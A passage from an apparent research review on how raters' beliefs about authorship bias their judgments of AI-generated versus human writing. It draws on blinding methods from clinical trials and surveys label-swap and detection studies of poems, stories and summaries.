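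Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients in the 12 trials with data on agreement. Unblinded assessors found 35% fewer failures than blinded assessors in the treatment groups, but only 18% fewer in the control groups. Developers who check annotators by their agreement with one another could miss a bias like this, because a small share of lopsided disagreements can bias the result even if most disagreements are noise that favours neither side.

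The bias varied widely across the trials, with the ratio ranging from 0.02 to 14.4. In one comparison of a new pill with an intravenous form of the same drug, it probably worked against the new treatment. Assessors who know the condition will favour whatever they hope or expect to be better, and in a comparison of AI and human writing that could be either one.

Moustgaard (2020) compared trials with one another and reached a different result. Across 142 meta-analyses, it found no evidence that blinding changed the estimated effects of treatments on average. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* helps explain the conflict. When researchers pooled objective outcomes, such as deaths, with subjective ones, unblinded assessment made no difference (a ratio of 1.01), but on subjective rating scales, unblinded assessors exaggerated treatment effects by 0.23 standard deviations.

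Unblinded trials can also differ from blinded trials in many other ways, which may hide a bias or create the appearance of one. *The impact of blinding on trial results* rates the evidence from comparing separate trials as low-certainty and the evidence from comparing blinded and unblinded assessors within one trial as moderate-certainty. Comparisons within trials are also a better guide to how people rate text, because both groups of assessors judge the same patients, as both groups of raters would judge the same text. But trials that employ two sets of assessors may be unusual. Moustgaard's result is also a good reason not to assume that every unblinded judgment is biased.

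### Side effects that reveal the treatment

Blinding in a trial can fail even when nobody is told who received the drug. If the drug causes a dry mouth and the placebo doesn't, patients can work out which they are taking, and so can any assessor who hears about the symptom. A model's writing style can reveal it in the same way. Raters who haven't been told which answer came from AI may still recognise it by its dashes.

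The problem is obvious with psychedelic drugs, because people can easily tell a full dose of LSD from a placebo. *Microdosing* means taking about a tenth of a dose in the hope of better mood or creativity. *Keeping the promise* points out that microdosing should in theory be easier to blind, because its effects are meant to be subtle. *Self-blinding citizen science to explore psychedelic microdosing* (Szigeti, Kartner and colleagues, 2021) tested microdosing with people who already planned to do it with their own supplies. Participants hid the drug in opaque capsules, made identical empty ones and sealed both kinds in envelopes with machine-readable codes. They then shuffled the envelopes, so that only the researchers could tell who had taken what. Of the 240 people who started, 191 completed the study.

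After four weeks, people who had taken microdoses reported better well-being and mindfulness than before, but their scores did not differ significantly from those of people who had taken only placebos. On days when people took a microdose, however, they scored higher than on placebo days, by 5.3 points for energy, 4.7 for creativity and 4.6 for mood. They also guessed correctly which capsule they had taken 72% of the time. Someone who knew only that three in four capsules were placebos, and guessed in that proportion, would have been right about 62% of the time.

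Szigeti and colleagues then added each participant's guess to the statistical model. The differences shrank to 2.4, 1.8 and 1.5 points, and none remained significant. Among people who had taken the same kind of capsule, those who believed it was a microdose reported better results in 21 of 22 comparisons. Neither the capsule's contents nor the guess made a significant difference to scores on tests of memory and reasoning. Most correct guesses seem to have come from bodily and perceptual sensations, which are unrelated to creativity, just as an em dash in a text about starch is unrelated to the chemistry.

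Participants in this study rated their own mood, so a belief could have changed the mood itself as well as the report of it. The same is true of a rater who says how much they enjoyed a short story, because believing that a machine wrote it may actually make it less enjoyable. A rater who checks whether a story contradicts itself is more like a participant taking the memory tests.

### Measuring whether a blind has held

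To find out whether blinding worked, researchers can ask people to guess which treatment they received or are assessing. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* notes that most trials don't ask. Those that do usually allow "don't know" as an answer and summarise the replies in an index. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) compares the main indices.

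*Bang's index* measures blinding separately in each arm, meaning each group of the trial. It is the share of people who guess correctly minus the share who guess wrongly:

$$B = \frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{\text{right} + \text{wrong} + \text{unsure}}$$

Bang's blinding index equals 1 if everyone guesses right, −1 if everyone guesses wrong and 0 if right and wrong guesses balance. By rough convention, a value between −0.2 and 0.2 indicates good blinding, although some researchers accept values up to 0.3.

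*James's index* gives one value for the whole trial, from 0 for no blinding to 1 for complete blinding, with 0.5 for random guessing. If $P_D$ is the share of people who answer "don't know", $P_O$ the share of wrong answers among those who do guess, and $P_E$ the share of wrong answers to expect if guesses were unrelated to the treatment, then

$$J = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + P_D + (1 - P_D)\,\frac{P_O - P_E}{P_E}\right]$$

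In a hypothetical example, 100 annotators see the two answers about bread, where AI wrote the one with dashes and a person wrote the plain one. When asked which answer came from AI, 60 choose correctly, 20 choose wrongly and 20 are unsure. Bang's index is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, well outside the usual limits. This does not by itself show that 40% of the annotators can recognise AI-generated text, although researchers often read the index as the share of people unblinded beyond chance.

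But these annotators may only be reacting to dashes. To check, a researcher could give another 100 annotators a pair in which a person wrote the answer with dashes and AI wrote the one without. If annotators can tell the source, 60 would again be right, but if they go by the dashes, only 40 would be.

| What annotators go by | Right, wrong, unsure when AI used the dashes | Right, wrong, unsure when a person used the dashes | Bang's index in each group | James's index |
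|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable signs of the source | 60, 20, 20 | 60, 20, 20 | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Dashes alone | 60, 20, 20 | 20, 60, 20 | 0.40 and −0.40 | 0.60 |

James's index would count the annotators who judge by the dashes as successfully blinded. In a drug trial that would usually be reasonable. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues describe an acupuncture trial in which all 42 patients who had real acupuncture, and 19 of the 21 who had the sham version, guessed that theirs was real. Both groups expected about the same benefit, so their beliefs barely distorted the comparison. With text, the shared belief may itself distort the ratings. If 60 annotators in each group think AI wrote the answer with dashes, a source penalty can lower that answer's rating whoever wrote it. An index calculated from correct guesses therefore cannot rule out a source penalty, which depends only on what raters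 believe.

James's index also rises with every "don't know". If 15 people in each arm guess correctly and the other 85 say they don't know, it reaches 0.85, even though every guess was right. People who give this answer can be sincere. In a statin trial, researchers later pressed patients on the drug who had said they didn't know to choose, and 79 guessed the drug and 86 the placebo. An annotator has more reason than these patients to hide a suspicion, since admitting it might cast doubt on their ratings.

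Experts cannot always identify what they expect to recognise. When renowned soloists guessed whether violins were new or old, their guesses scored −0.09 and 0.14 on Bang's index, close to chance. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, He, Kwan and colleagues (2023) had ten cardiologists review and correct initial estimates of how well a heart was pumping, without telling them whether AI or a human sonographer had made each estimate. The researchers had the AI mark up only one heartbeat per scan, because marking every heartbeat, as it could have done, would have revealed the source. The cardiologists guessed the source after each of 3,495 scans. They were right 32.3% of the time, wrong 24.2% and unsure 43.4%. Bang's index was 0.088 for the AI's estimates and 0.075 for the sonographers', again close to chance.

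### When the outcome leads to the guess

The main objection to all such measures is that a correct guess may result from the outcome rather than cause it. Patients who recover tend to conclude that they had the real drug. Suppose 60 out of 100 patients recover on a drug and 40 out of 100 recover on a placebo. Everyone who recovers guesses "drug" and everyone else guesses "placebo". In each arm 60 people are right and 40 are wrong, so Bang's index is 0.20 in both, even though nobody's belief affected their recovery.

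Adjusting for the guess erases a real effect in this example. Everybody who guessed "drug" recovered, whichever pill they took, and nobody who guessed "placebo" did, so the drug appears to do nothing among people with the same guess. Szigeti and colleagues' result could have arisen in the same way, at least in part, because participants guessed only after reporting their mood, energy and creativity. In a later survey, 86% said they had already been wondering about the capsule before they were asked about it. That makes it more likely that the belief came first, but it relies on people remembering when they began to wonder.

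The cardiologists in He and colleagues' trial may also have based their guesses on what they found in the scans. They changed the AI's estimates by an average of 1.85 percentage points when they were unsure of the source, 3.64 when they thought AI had made the estimate, and 3.38 when they thought a sonographer had. An odd-looking estimate may have prompted both a guess and a correction. The small difference between 3.64 and 3.38 is little evidence that the cardiologists penalised estimates they attributed to AI. When sonographers had made the estimates, the cardiologists changed them slightly less if they suspected AI (3.82 points) than if they suspected a sonographer (4.00).

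Raters could also guess the source from the quality they perceive. A rater may find one answer about bread less helpful, remember that chatbots are often unhelpful, and conclude that AI wrote it. The low rating would then accompany the guess even though the rater hadn't marked the answer down for being AI-generated. A correlation between suspecting AI and giving low ratings is therefore weak evidence of bias unless there is evidence of which came first.

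Researchers usually respond by collecting guesses early. In a drug trial, they can ask patients within the first days, before the treatment has had time to work. If patients already guess better than chance, the likely explanation is side effects, because they can't be guessing from their improvement. Assessors can also be asked to guess before they give their judgement. *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China* describes a trial in which three senior radiologists had to say whether material had been prepared by AI or a junior colleague before they made their own diagnosis. They were right in 26.8% of cases, wrong in 24.9% and unsure in 48.3%, with values on Bang's index of 0.007 and −0.031.

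Early guessing works less well for text. A drug may cause a dry mouth weeks before it relieves depression, but a reader takes in an answer's style and content at about the same time. Asking for the guess first can also change the rating. Researchers could avoid that by having one group guess and another rate, but a clumsy answer might still look AI-generated to the first group and get low ratings from the second. To find out whether believing a text is AI-generated lowers its rating, they have to change what raters believe about the author while keeping the text the same.

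## The same text under different author labels

The simplest way to change who raters think wrote a text, without changing the text itself, is to label it. Researchers take one passage, credit it to a person for some raters and to AI for others, and compare the ratings. Both groups read the same words, so any reliable difference in their ratings has to come from the label.

### Queneau's bus passenger

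In 1947 the French writer Raymond Queneau published *Exercises in Style*, which tells the same story, about an argument on a bus, in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, chose 30 of these versions from Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a telegraphic version and one in Cockney dialect. For each style, they gave GPT-4 the plainest version of the story and a short instruction, such as to rewrite it as science fiction. This produced 30 pairs, each with a human and an AI-generated text in the same style.

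The researchers recruited 580 people through Prolific and showed each five pairs of passages. They analysed the choices of 556, after excluding two who ran out of time and 22 who failed attention checks. For each pair, people chose the passage that better matched the named style, so the author's identity should have been irrelevant. One group saw the passages labelled A and B, with no mention of AI in the task. A second group saw the correct labels, "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". A third group saw the same labels swapped.

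People chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. Haverals and Martin define the bias as the gap between the last two figures, 13.7 percentage points. Swapping the labels raised GPT-4's score on the Bradley-Terry scale by about 0.56, roughly two thirds of the plain answer's lead in the bread example. People without labels took 115.7 seconds to decide, compared with about 90 for those with labels, who may have used them as a shortcut.

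Thirteen language models, all now old, did the same task. They chose GPT-4's passage 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped labels, a bias of 34.3 points. Every model had a larger bias than the human participants. In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages written by each of the 14, and the bias was 25.8 points. Haverals and Martin suggest that models absorb the preference for text labelled as human from their training text and from human feedback, but neither experiment tested this.

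The human figure may partly reflect deference to published literature, because the labels compared a named author and translator with a machine. The bias remained in models when Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but they didn't repeat it with people. Most of the people had never heard of Queneau's book, and leaving out those who knew it made little difference, but a translator's credit looks literary even to someone who doesn't recognise the name.

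The analysis also treats each person's five choices as independent, which makes the result look more precise than it is. But the difference is large enough that it would still be statistically significant even if each person's five choices provided no more information than one.

### Reasons that changed with the label

The models had to explain their choices, and their explanations often changed with the labels. In one case, GPT-4o mini compared Wright's Cockney passage with a version by Llama 4 Maverick. When the labels were correct, GPT-4o mini chose Wright's passage and praised its phonetic spellings and slang as "a vibrant and lively representation of Cockney speech". When the labels were swapped, it chose the Llama version and called Wright's passage "overly exaggerated and difficult to follow".

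Haverals and Martin collected 5,846 pairs of explanations in which one model discussed the same two texts, once with the correct author labels and once with the labels swapped. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of the pairs. When both explanations discussed whether the texts obeyed a formal rule, the model reversed which text it favoured on that point in 30.1% of cases, compared with 9.0% when both discussed clarity. In 85% to 97% of these reversals, depending on the criterion, the model favoured whichever text was labelled as human-written.

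These explanations are weak evidence about how the models decided. Each model chose first and explained afterwards, so, as Haverals and Martin warn, it may have been justifying a choice the label had already determined. They asked people only for choices, not explanations, so the study doesn't show whether human raters reverse their standards in the same way.

One exercise asked for a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, in this case "e". GPT-4's attempt contained nine. Models chose it in 28.9% of runs when it was correctly labelled and in 63.9% when it was labelled as human-written. Among people, the share choosing it fell from 38.7% with the correct label to 18.2% with the human one. The two groups had only 31 and 33 people, so the fall could be chance, but there is no sign that the human label made people more willing to accept the broken rule.

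If human raters do sometimes reverse their standards, their explanations of why they dislike a text will be misleading. A rater might enjoy three parallel phrases in a newspaper column but find the same phrases formulaic when a chatbot seems to have written them. The rater would sincerely report disliking the phrases, which sounds like feature dislike. But it would be a source penalty, because the dislike would disappear if the rater learned that a person had written them.

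### Larger shifts on ordinary writing

An earlier study, *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024), found a stronger effect on more everyday tasks. MTurk workers compared human-written texts with texts by GPT-4o, Claude 2 or a small Llama model. They made 16,200 judgments, choosing the more readable of two encyclopedia paragraphs, the better summary of a news article or the more persuasive of two arguments. The table shows how often raters in both studies chose the AI-generated text.

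| Study | Task and raters | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Gap between swapped and correct, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haverals and Martin | Literary style, people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 |
| Haverals and Martin | Literary style, models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Readability, people | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 33.2 |
| Zhu and colleagues | News summaries, people | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 37.3 |
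| Zhu and colleagues | Persuasion, people | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 32.1 |

The MTurk workers may have relied more on the labels because their two texts were so alike. Queneau's science fiction, with its Martians and invented words, is very different from GPT-4's, whereas two summaries of one news article may differ in only a few details. The workers may also have treated "Human Generated" as the correct answer to a task they wanted to finish. Neither study can distinguish between these explanations.

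The group without labels is also an imperfect baseline, because Zhu and colleagues asked these workers to guess which text a person had written before choosing the better one, so they were already thinking about AI. Their guesses were wrong 49.9% of the time for encyclopedia paragraphs, 43.1% for summaries and 50.1% for arguments. The labels had a large effect even though workers without them could barely identify the AI-generated text.

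### Sixteen attempts to remove the penalty

The largest body of evidence comes from Raj, Berg and Seamans. In March 2023, their paper *Art-ificial Intelligence* reported that disclosing AI authorship had no meaningful effect on how people evaluated writing, but they continued testing until June 2024 and changed their conclusion. Their later paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, published in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants. Each participant read a poem or story, usually written by ChatGPT, and rated it after being told who wrote it. In most of the experiments, the human author was described only as "a participant in a prior study", so a famous name cannot explain the results.

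*The authenticity penalty*, a trade-press summary of the research, reports that disclosing AI authorship significantly lowered ratings in 14 of the 16 experiments, and that the pooled average effect was 0.24 standard deviations. Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works, describes this as an average drop of 6.2%. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a random rating given under the human label would be higher than one given under the AI label about 57% of the time, which is a modest advantage.

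In *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026), Raj says the team tried to "break" the effect. They first varied the writing itself, because they thought readers might object most to AI when a text seemed especially human. They compared first-person with third-person narration, poetry with prose, emotional with neutral pieces, and human characters with animals, aliens and robots. In one experiment the penalty was smaller for stories about aliens, but a follow-up did not confirm this.

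In another experiment, with 3,590 people, half judged the writing as art and half judged its objective quality and coherence, which is closer to the usual annotation guidelines. The penalty for an AI label did not differ reliably between the groups, so an employer can't assume that telling annotators to be objective will remove it.

Raj and colleagues also tried to improve people's opinion of the AI. Some participants first read an article about its emotional or cognitive abilities, which changed their view of AI but not the penalty. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture made the penalty larger in one experiment, but two follow-ups with similar changes found no such effect.

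Participants marked a text down about as much when they believed a person had written it with AI as when they believed AI had written it alone. The final experiment used five prize-winning short stories from 2018 to 2022, which were almost certainly written without AI, so poor AI writing could not have caused any drop in their ratings. Crediting them to AI lowered their appeal by 0.393 points, and crediting them to a person using AI lowered it by 0.390.

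### Authenticity and effort

In eight of the experiments, participants also rated how authentic the writing seemed. The researchers used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which divides the effect of the label into a part that goes through perceived authenticity and a part that doesn't. According to *The authenticity penalty*, the pooled result was

$$\underbrace{-0.327}_{\text{total}} \approx \underbrace{-0.292}_{\text{through authenticity}} + \underbrace{(-0.034)}_{\text{remainder}}$$

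About nine tenths of the penalty was therefore associated with lower perceived authenticity, and the remainder was not significantly different from zero.

This doesn't prove that authenticity caused the lower ratings. The researchers randomly assigned the labels but not how authentic a story felt, so a reader who disliked a story could have called it inauthentic for that reason. In some of the experiments, the author's apparent effort and apparent understanding of human feelings also accounted for the penalty. Raj and colleagues prefer authenticity as the explanation because it accounted for the penalty in every experiment that measured it. But readers who rate authenticity may be reporting a general impression that covers all these qualities.

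Readers can reasonably look for authenticity in a poem about regret, but it matters little in the answer to a factual question, such as whether bread keeps in the fridge. If authenticity explains the penalty, factual answers should be penalised less than fiction. Zhu and colleagues' results are evidence against this explanation because the labels had their largest effect on news summaries.

A smaller experiment shows that people can notice an author label without rating the text much lower. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) showed each participant one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They credited the story to a human writer, credited it to Claude or named no author. On a seven-point scale, the average ratings were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the Claude label and 4.37 with no label, and the differences were not significant. But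 participants typically guessed that the story had taken 148 minutes to write if they thought a person wrote it, and 6 minutes if they thought Claude did.

Ratings under the human and AI labels differed by about 0.14 standard deviations. With 254 participants in three groups, the study was too small to distinguish a penalty of the size Raj and colleagues found from no penalty. The average may also obscure differences between readers. People with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story if they thought AI had written it, but people with a high opinion of AI were not.

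A label can also fail to produce the intended belief. Todasco and Cesare recruited 300 people but excluded 43 from the analysis because they could not correctly say who the author was supposed to be. The failure rate was highest, at 27%, among people who read one particular story under the human label. Some of those who failed had probably forgotten the label, but others may have disbelieved it because the story sounded like AI.

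When people choose between a text labelled as AI and one labelled as human, they could be penalising AI or rewarding the human author, and an unlabelled group helps to tell which. In an experiment on personal messages described by the University of Michigan, people who knew nothing about the author judged the sender as favourably as people who knew a human wrote the message. Only the AI label changed their impression, which suggests a penalty. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, the unlabelled stories had the lowest average rating, but the differences could be due to chance.

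### Paying for the end of a story

Anyone who sees "written by ChatGPT" above a poem can guess that the study is about attitudes to AI. Haverals and Martin's participants saw a human label next to an AI label five times, which made the purpose easy to guess. Guessing it could have shifted their choices toward or away from the text labelled as AI.

De Quidt and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Their mild pushes in opposite directions opened a gap of 0.13 standard deviations, and their stronger pushes opened a gap of 0.6. The two labels could produce about half of the 0.24 that Raj and colleagues found if they act like the mild pushes, and all of it if they act like the stronger ones. None of these label experiments used such pushes to measure demand directly.

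Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, instead measured how much readers valued a story in money and time. They had 654 people read the opening of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the American author Jason Brown. Half believed that Brown had written it, and half learned that ChatGPT had. The story broke off in the middle, and participants stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes they would spend copying out text, to read the ending. The researchers then drew an amount at random, and participants who had offered at least that much got the ending in exchange for the drawn amount. Under this rule, people have no reason to offer more or less than the ending is worth to them.

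The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations. But the two groups' offers differed by only 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes, and both groups spent about the same time reading. Just over a third of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Among them, the AI label lowered ratings by 0.5 standard deviations but still made no significant difference to the offers. A demand response would produce this pattern, because participants could lower a rating for free but had to give up part of a bonus to offer money.

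A sincere but modest penalty would also produce this payment result in a study of this size. People who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered about 4.8 cents more for its ending, so a sincere drop of 0.28 standard deviations in the ratings would lower the average offer by only about 1.3 cents. Abel and Johnson could rule out only drops in the average offer larger than 0.18 standard deviations, which their other figures suggest is two or three cents. People may also want to know how a story ends even if they think it is badly written. The payment result is therefore compatible with a demand response but doesn't show that one occurred.

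Memory tests provide some evidence that labels affect more than what people report. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, the share of people who remembered who had said a particular line was 6.6 percentage points lower in the AI group. Long et al., in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested public health messages on 1,500 people. Those who knew from the start that AI had written a message retained 17% less of its information. Participants may have read less carefully once they believed the text was AI-generated, which seems more likely than forgetting things to please the researchers. If so, an annotator with the same belief could miss an answer's merits as well as its mistakes.

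### Beliefs that readers would not have formed

In a blind evaluation, raters can apply a source penalty only if the text itself makes them suspect AI, whereas label experiments state an author. Zhu and colleagues' workers reacted strongly to labels but could hardly identify AI-generated text without them. Long et al. likewise found that people did not suspect AI when a professional-quality message came without a disclosure. Such readers may apply almost no source penalty in a blind evaluation, even if they would heavily mark down a text with an AI label.

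Suppose 30% of raters suspect AI wrote an answer, and each of them lowers its rating by the 0.24 standard deviations that Raj and colleagues measured. The average rating then falls by only about 0.07 standard deviations. But the penalty per suspicious rater could be larger than 0.24, because raters who recognise AI-generated text unaided are probably unlike the average member of an online panel. They may have read far more of it and be more tired of it. The effect of a label could therefore be larger or smaller than the effect of recognition.

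Changing the label also doesn't show why raters' belief about the author matters. A researcher could credit the bread answer with the dashes to a baker for half the raters and to ChatGPT for the other half. If the second group rated it lower, they might object to machine authorship itself, or they might expect a chatbot to be wrong about starch. The second possibility is realistic, since *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a representative sample of British adults considered an article less accurate when it had an AI label. Zhu and colleagues looked through some of their AI-generated texts and noticed no invented facts, but their raters had no such assurance. Giving both groups of bread raters the same trusted fact-check would help separate the two explanations.

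## Readers who suspect AI without being told

Without a label, raters have to form their own belief about who wrote a text. Whether that belief changes their ratings depends partly on what other texts they think they are reading.

### Airbnb hosts and the Replicant Effect

Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, tested whether people trust an Airbnb host less if they think AI wrote the host's profile. People had written every profile in the study. In one experiment, 389 MTurk workers read ten profiles and rated how far they expected each host to keep a clean home, care about a guest's needs and deal honestly. Some of them first watched a video of an invented AI system and were told that it had written all ten. They gave an average rating of 66.64 out of 100, the same as workers who believed that the hosts had written everything.

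In two further experiments, participants believed they were reading a mixture of AI-generated and human profiles. They now trusted hosts less when a profile was labelled as AI-generated or when they suspected it was. Jakesch and colleagues called this the *Replicant Effect*, after the artificial people in the film *Blade Runner*. Although people had written all the profiles, different participants tended to suspect the same ones, so they must have shared some idea of how a machine would write.

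One possible explanation is that using AI looks like a choice only when some hosts don't use it. If every host relies on the same software, its use tells a guest nothing about a particular host. When only some hosts use it, the guest may take AI use as a sign that a host is lazy or has something to hide.

A mixture isn't always necessary, though. Raj and colleagues' participants each read one poem or story with one label, and still rated it lower when they thought AI had written it. This may be because they were rating the writing itself, whereas a host can keep a clean flat no matter who wrote the profile.

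Annotators who compare two responses for a developer will usually know that models wrote both. That puts them closer to the workers who believed AI had written all ten profiles, and a source penalty that applies equally to both responses cannot affect the choice between them. A penalty could affect the choice if annotators suspected the developer of including human-written answers. Researchers who compare models with human writers deliberately include both kinds of text.

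### Poems that readers took for human

Porter and Machery (2024) gave 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a well-known poet, such as Shakespeare or Sylvia Plath, and five that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in that poet's style. Readers correctly judged whether a person or AI had written a poem 46.6% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. With more than 16,000 judgements, the shortfall is too large to be chance. Readers could to some extent tell the two kinds of poem apart, but they tended to attribute the AI-generated ones to people.

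Another 696 readers rated a selection of the poems for qualities such as beauty, rhythm and originality, and gave the AI-generated poems higher ratings for almost all of them. Porter and Machery think that people who seldom read poetry enjoy AI-generated poems because the poems are easier to follow, and then conclude that a person wrote them because they expect AI to write badly.

Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025), in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, ran a similar test in Czech, a language that makes up less than 1% of typical training data. They cut Czech poems at a natural break and had GPT-4.5 write the next stanza. Each of the 126 readers saw 16 stanzas, some by the model and some by the original poet, but never both continuations of the same poem. For each stanza, they guessed the author and rated how much they liked it, how imaginative it was and whether it made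 sense.

The readers guessed correctly 45.8% of the time. They were right about half the time with nonsense verse, but only 40.2% of the time with contemporary poems. Most of the contemporary poets wrote free verse, which GPT-4.5 often continued in rhyme. It continued one poem, about two old acquaintances meeting among tanks of jellyfish, with a rhyming stanza that Marklová and colleagues compare to clichéd romantic poetry. Readers thought the model's contemporary stanzas made more sense than the poets' own, which may be why they so often thought people had written the model's stanzas.

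In a study by Marklová and colleagues, readers rated how much they liked AI-generated and human-written stanzas on a scale from 0 to 4. The AI stanzas averaged 2.0 and the human ones 1.4. But when the researchers grouped the same ratings by readers' guesses about authorship, stanzas taken for human averaged 2.3 and those taken for AI averaged 1.0. Readers therefore preferred the stanzas they thought were human, and this preference was about twice as large as their preference for the stanzas AI had actually written.

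### Suspicion that follows dislike

Readers rated stanzas 1.3 points lower when they thought AI wrote them, but that belief may not have caused the lower ratings. Readers who disliked a stanza may have decided afterwards that AI wrote it, just as patients who recover tend to conclude that they had the real drug. Marklová and colleagues say that they cannot tell from their data which came first, and that both may happen.

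Readers could produce a gap of this size just by guessing "AI" more often when they dislike a text. Suppose 100 readers don't care who wrote a stanza. Fifty like it and rate it 3, and fifty dislike it and rate it 1. If 80% of the first group guess "human" and 80% of the second guess "AI", the stanza averages 2.6 among readers who guessed "human" and 1.4 among those who guessed "AI", a gap of 1.2 points.

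Marklová and colleagues asked readers to guess the authorship of each stanza before rating it, but after reading all of it. Readers were also no more accurate when they felt confident, so confidence does not show which of them had really recognised something.

### Short stories with true and false labels

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University studied authorship labels and readers' guesses about authorship separately. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* describes the version of the study they published in 2026. In the label experiment, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told each participant who had written the story, sometimes falsely.

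Readers rated a story higher if they believed a person had written it, regardless of who actually wrote it. They also rated the AI-generated stories higher than the human ones, by 6% for quality and 8% for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026). ChatGPT's stories received the highest ratings when they were labelled as human-written, according to the publisher's statement in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). Because the researchers chose the labels, dislike of a story cannot explain the effect of believing that AI wrote it. The advantage of the AI-generated stories is less certain, because there were only three stories of each kind, and one weak human story or one good ChatGPT story could account for much of the difference.

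Sears and Weisberg also had 905 people read two stories on the same theme and pick the one written by a person. Participants were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in another. *Bot or not*, the preprint of the study, reports that people who said they knew a lot about AI did better, while people who said they knew a lot about fiction did not. Experience with AI may therefore help readers tell the stories apart in a way that experience with fiction doesn't, although expertise was self-reported.

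### The claim that readers attribute first

In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, the journalist Max Read discusses a *New York Times* quiz that showed people pairs of passages, one by a person and one by AI, and asked which read better. He notes that people in label experiments consistently choose whatever they believe a person wrote, and that people can often tell the two styles apart but attribute them to the wrong authors, as Porter and Machery's readers did. He infers that people taking a blind test first decide from the style which passage is human, then prefer it. Such a test would often measure how accurate people's rules of thumb for spotting AI text are, even though it seems to measure which text is better.

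Porter and Machery propose the reverse order, in which readers like the poem first and infer from this that a human wrote it. Both explanations predict that people will prefer texts they think humans wrote, so that correlation doesn't show which is right. The explanations differ on what should happen once readers become good at spotting AI.

A little algebra makes the difference clearer. Suppose a text loses $s$ points whenever a reader suspects AI, and readers identify the author correctly in a share $c$ of cases, with as many AI-generated texts as human ones. Let $q$ be the lead that AI-generated texts would have if readers believed the same thing about the author of every text. Their actual lead is then

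$$L = q - s\,(2c - 1)$$

The bracket is the difference between how often readers suspect the AI-generated texts and how often they suspect the human ones. If readers guess at chance, $c$ is 0.5, they suspect both kinds of text equally often, and the penalty disappears from the comparison. The strongest form of Read's argument sets $q$ to zero. AI-generated text then wins only while readers are wrong more often than right, and it loses once their rules of thumb become more accurate than chance. Read himself makes a weaker claim, that preference tests are "often" tests of identification.

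The poetry studies contain enough numbers to check this. In their rating experiment, Porter and Machery told some readers that AI had written all the poems and others that a person had. Readers who were told it was AI rated overall quality 0.81 points lower on a seven-point scale, and this difference can stand in for $s$. For the Czech stanzas, the only available figure is the gap of 1.3 in ratings between stanzas guessed to be AI and stanzas guessed to be human. That is probably too large, since some readers guessed "AI" because they disliked the stanza.

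| Study | Correct guesses | Loss when readers suspect AI | AI's lead if only the guesses mattered | AI's actual lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porter and Machery | 46.6% | 0.81 | 0.06 | 1.05 |
| Marklová and colleagues | 45.8% | up to 1.3 | up to 0.11 | 0.6 |

Mistaken guesses explain only a small part of AI's lead in either study. The calculation is rough, since Porter and Machery measured guesses and ratings in different groups and the two studies used different scales. But the guesses were too close to chance to produce leads this large.

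Even without the algebra, Porter and Machery's ratings imply that readers liked something about the AI poems themselves. About two thirds of the readers were told that all the poems had the same kind of author, so they had no reason to credit some to people and others to AI. For AI's average lead of 1.05 points to come only from the remaining third, its lead there would have had to be about three points, which is hardly believable on a seven-point scale. The preference may be weaker evidence of ChatGPT's skill than it seems, because the human poems came from authors such as Chaucer and T. S. Eliot, and nine in ten participants read poetry a few times a year at most.

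Readers can also choose between texts without thinking about AI. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, participants compared moral passages by people with passages by a computer, and only afterwards said who they thought had written them. Seven participants (2.5%) suspected AI, while 153 thought undergraduates had written them. Not many of the choices can have depended on a belief about AI. But the study dates from 2024, and people who read chatbots' prose every day have probably become more suspicious since.

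### What happens when readers guess better

Read's argument is more convincing as a forecast. A source penalty that cancels out when readers guess at chance will show up in the averages once they guess well. If Porter and Machery's readers had been right 90% of the time and nothing else had changed, AI's lead would have shrunk from 1.05 points to about 0.34. If the whole gap of 1.3 were a source penalty, the Czech stanzas would have lost their lead at about 69% accuracy. If much of the gap came from dislike, they would have lost it at some higher accuracy or not at all.

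*A moral Turing test* (2026) describes a series of experiments in which people tried to tell whether a person or a language model had written the justification for a choice. Their accuracy was consistently above chance but stayed below 75%. At 75% accuracy, half of any source penalty would show up in the average rating difference between AI-generated and human text.

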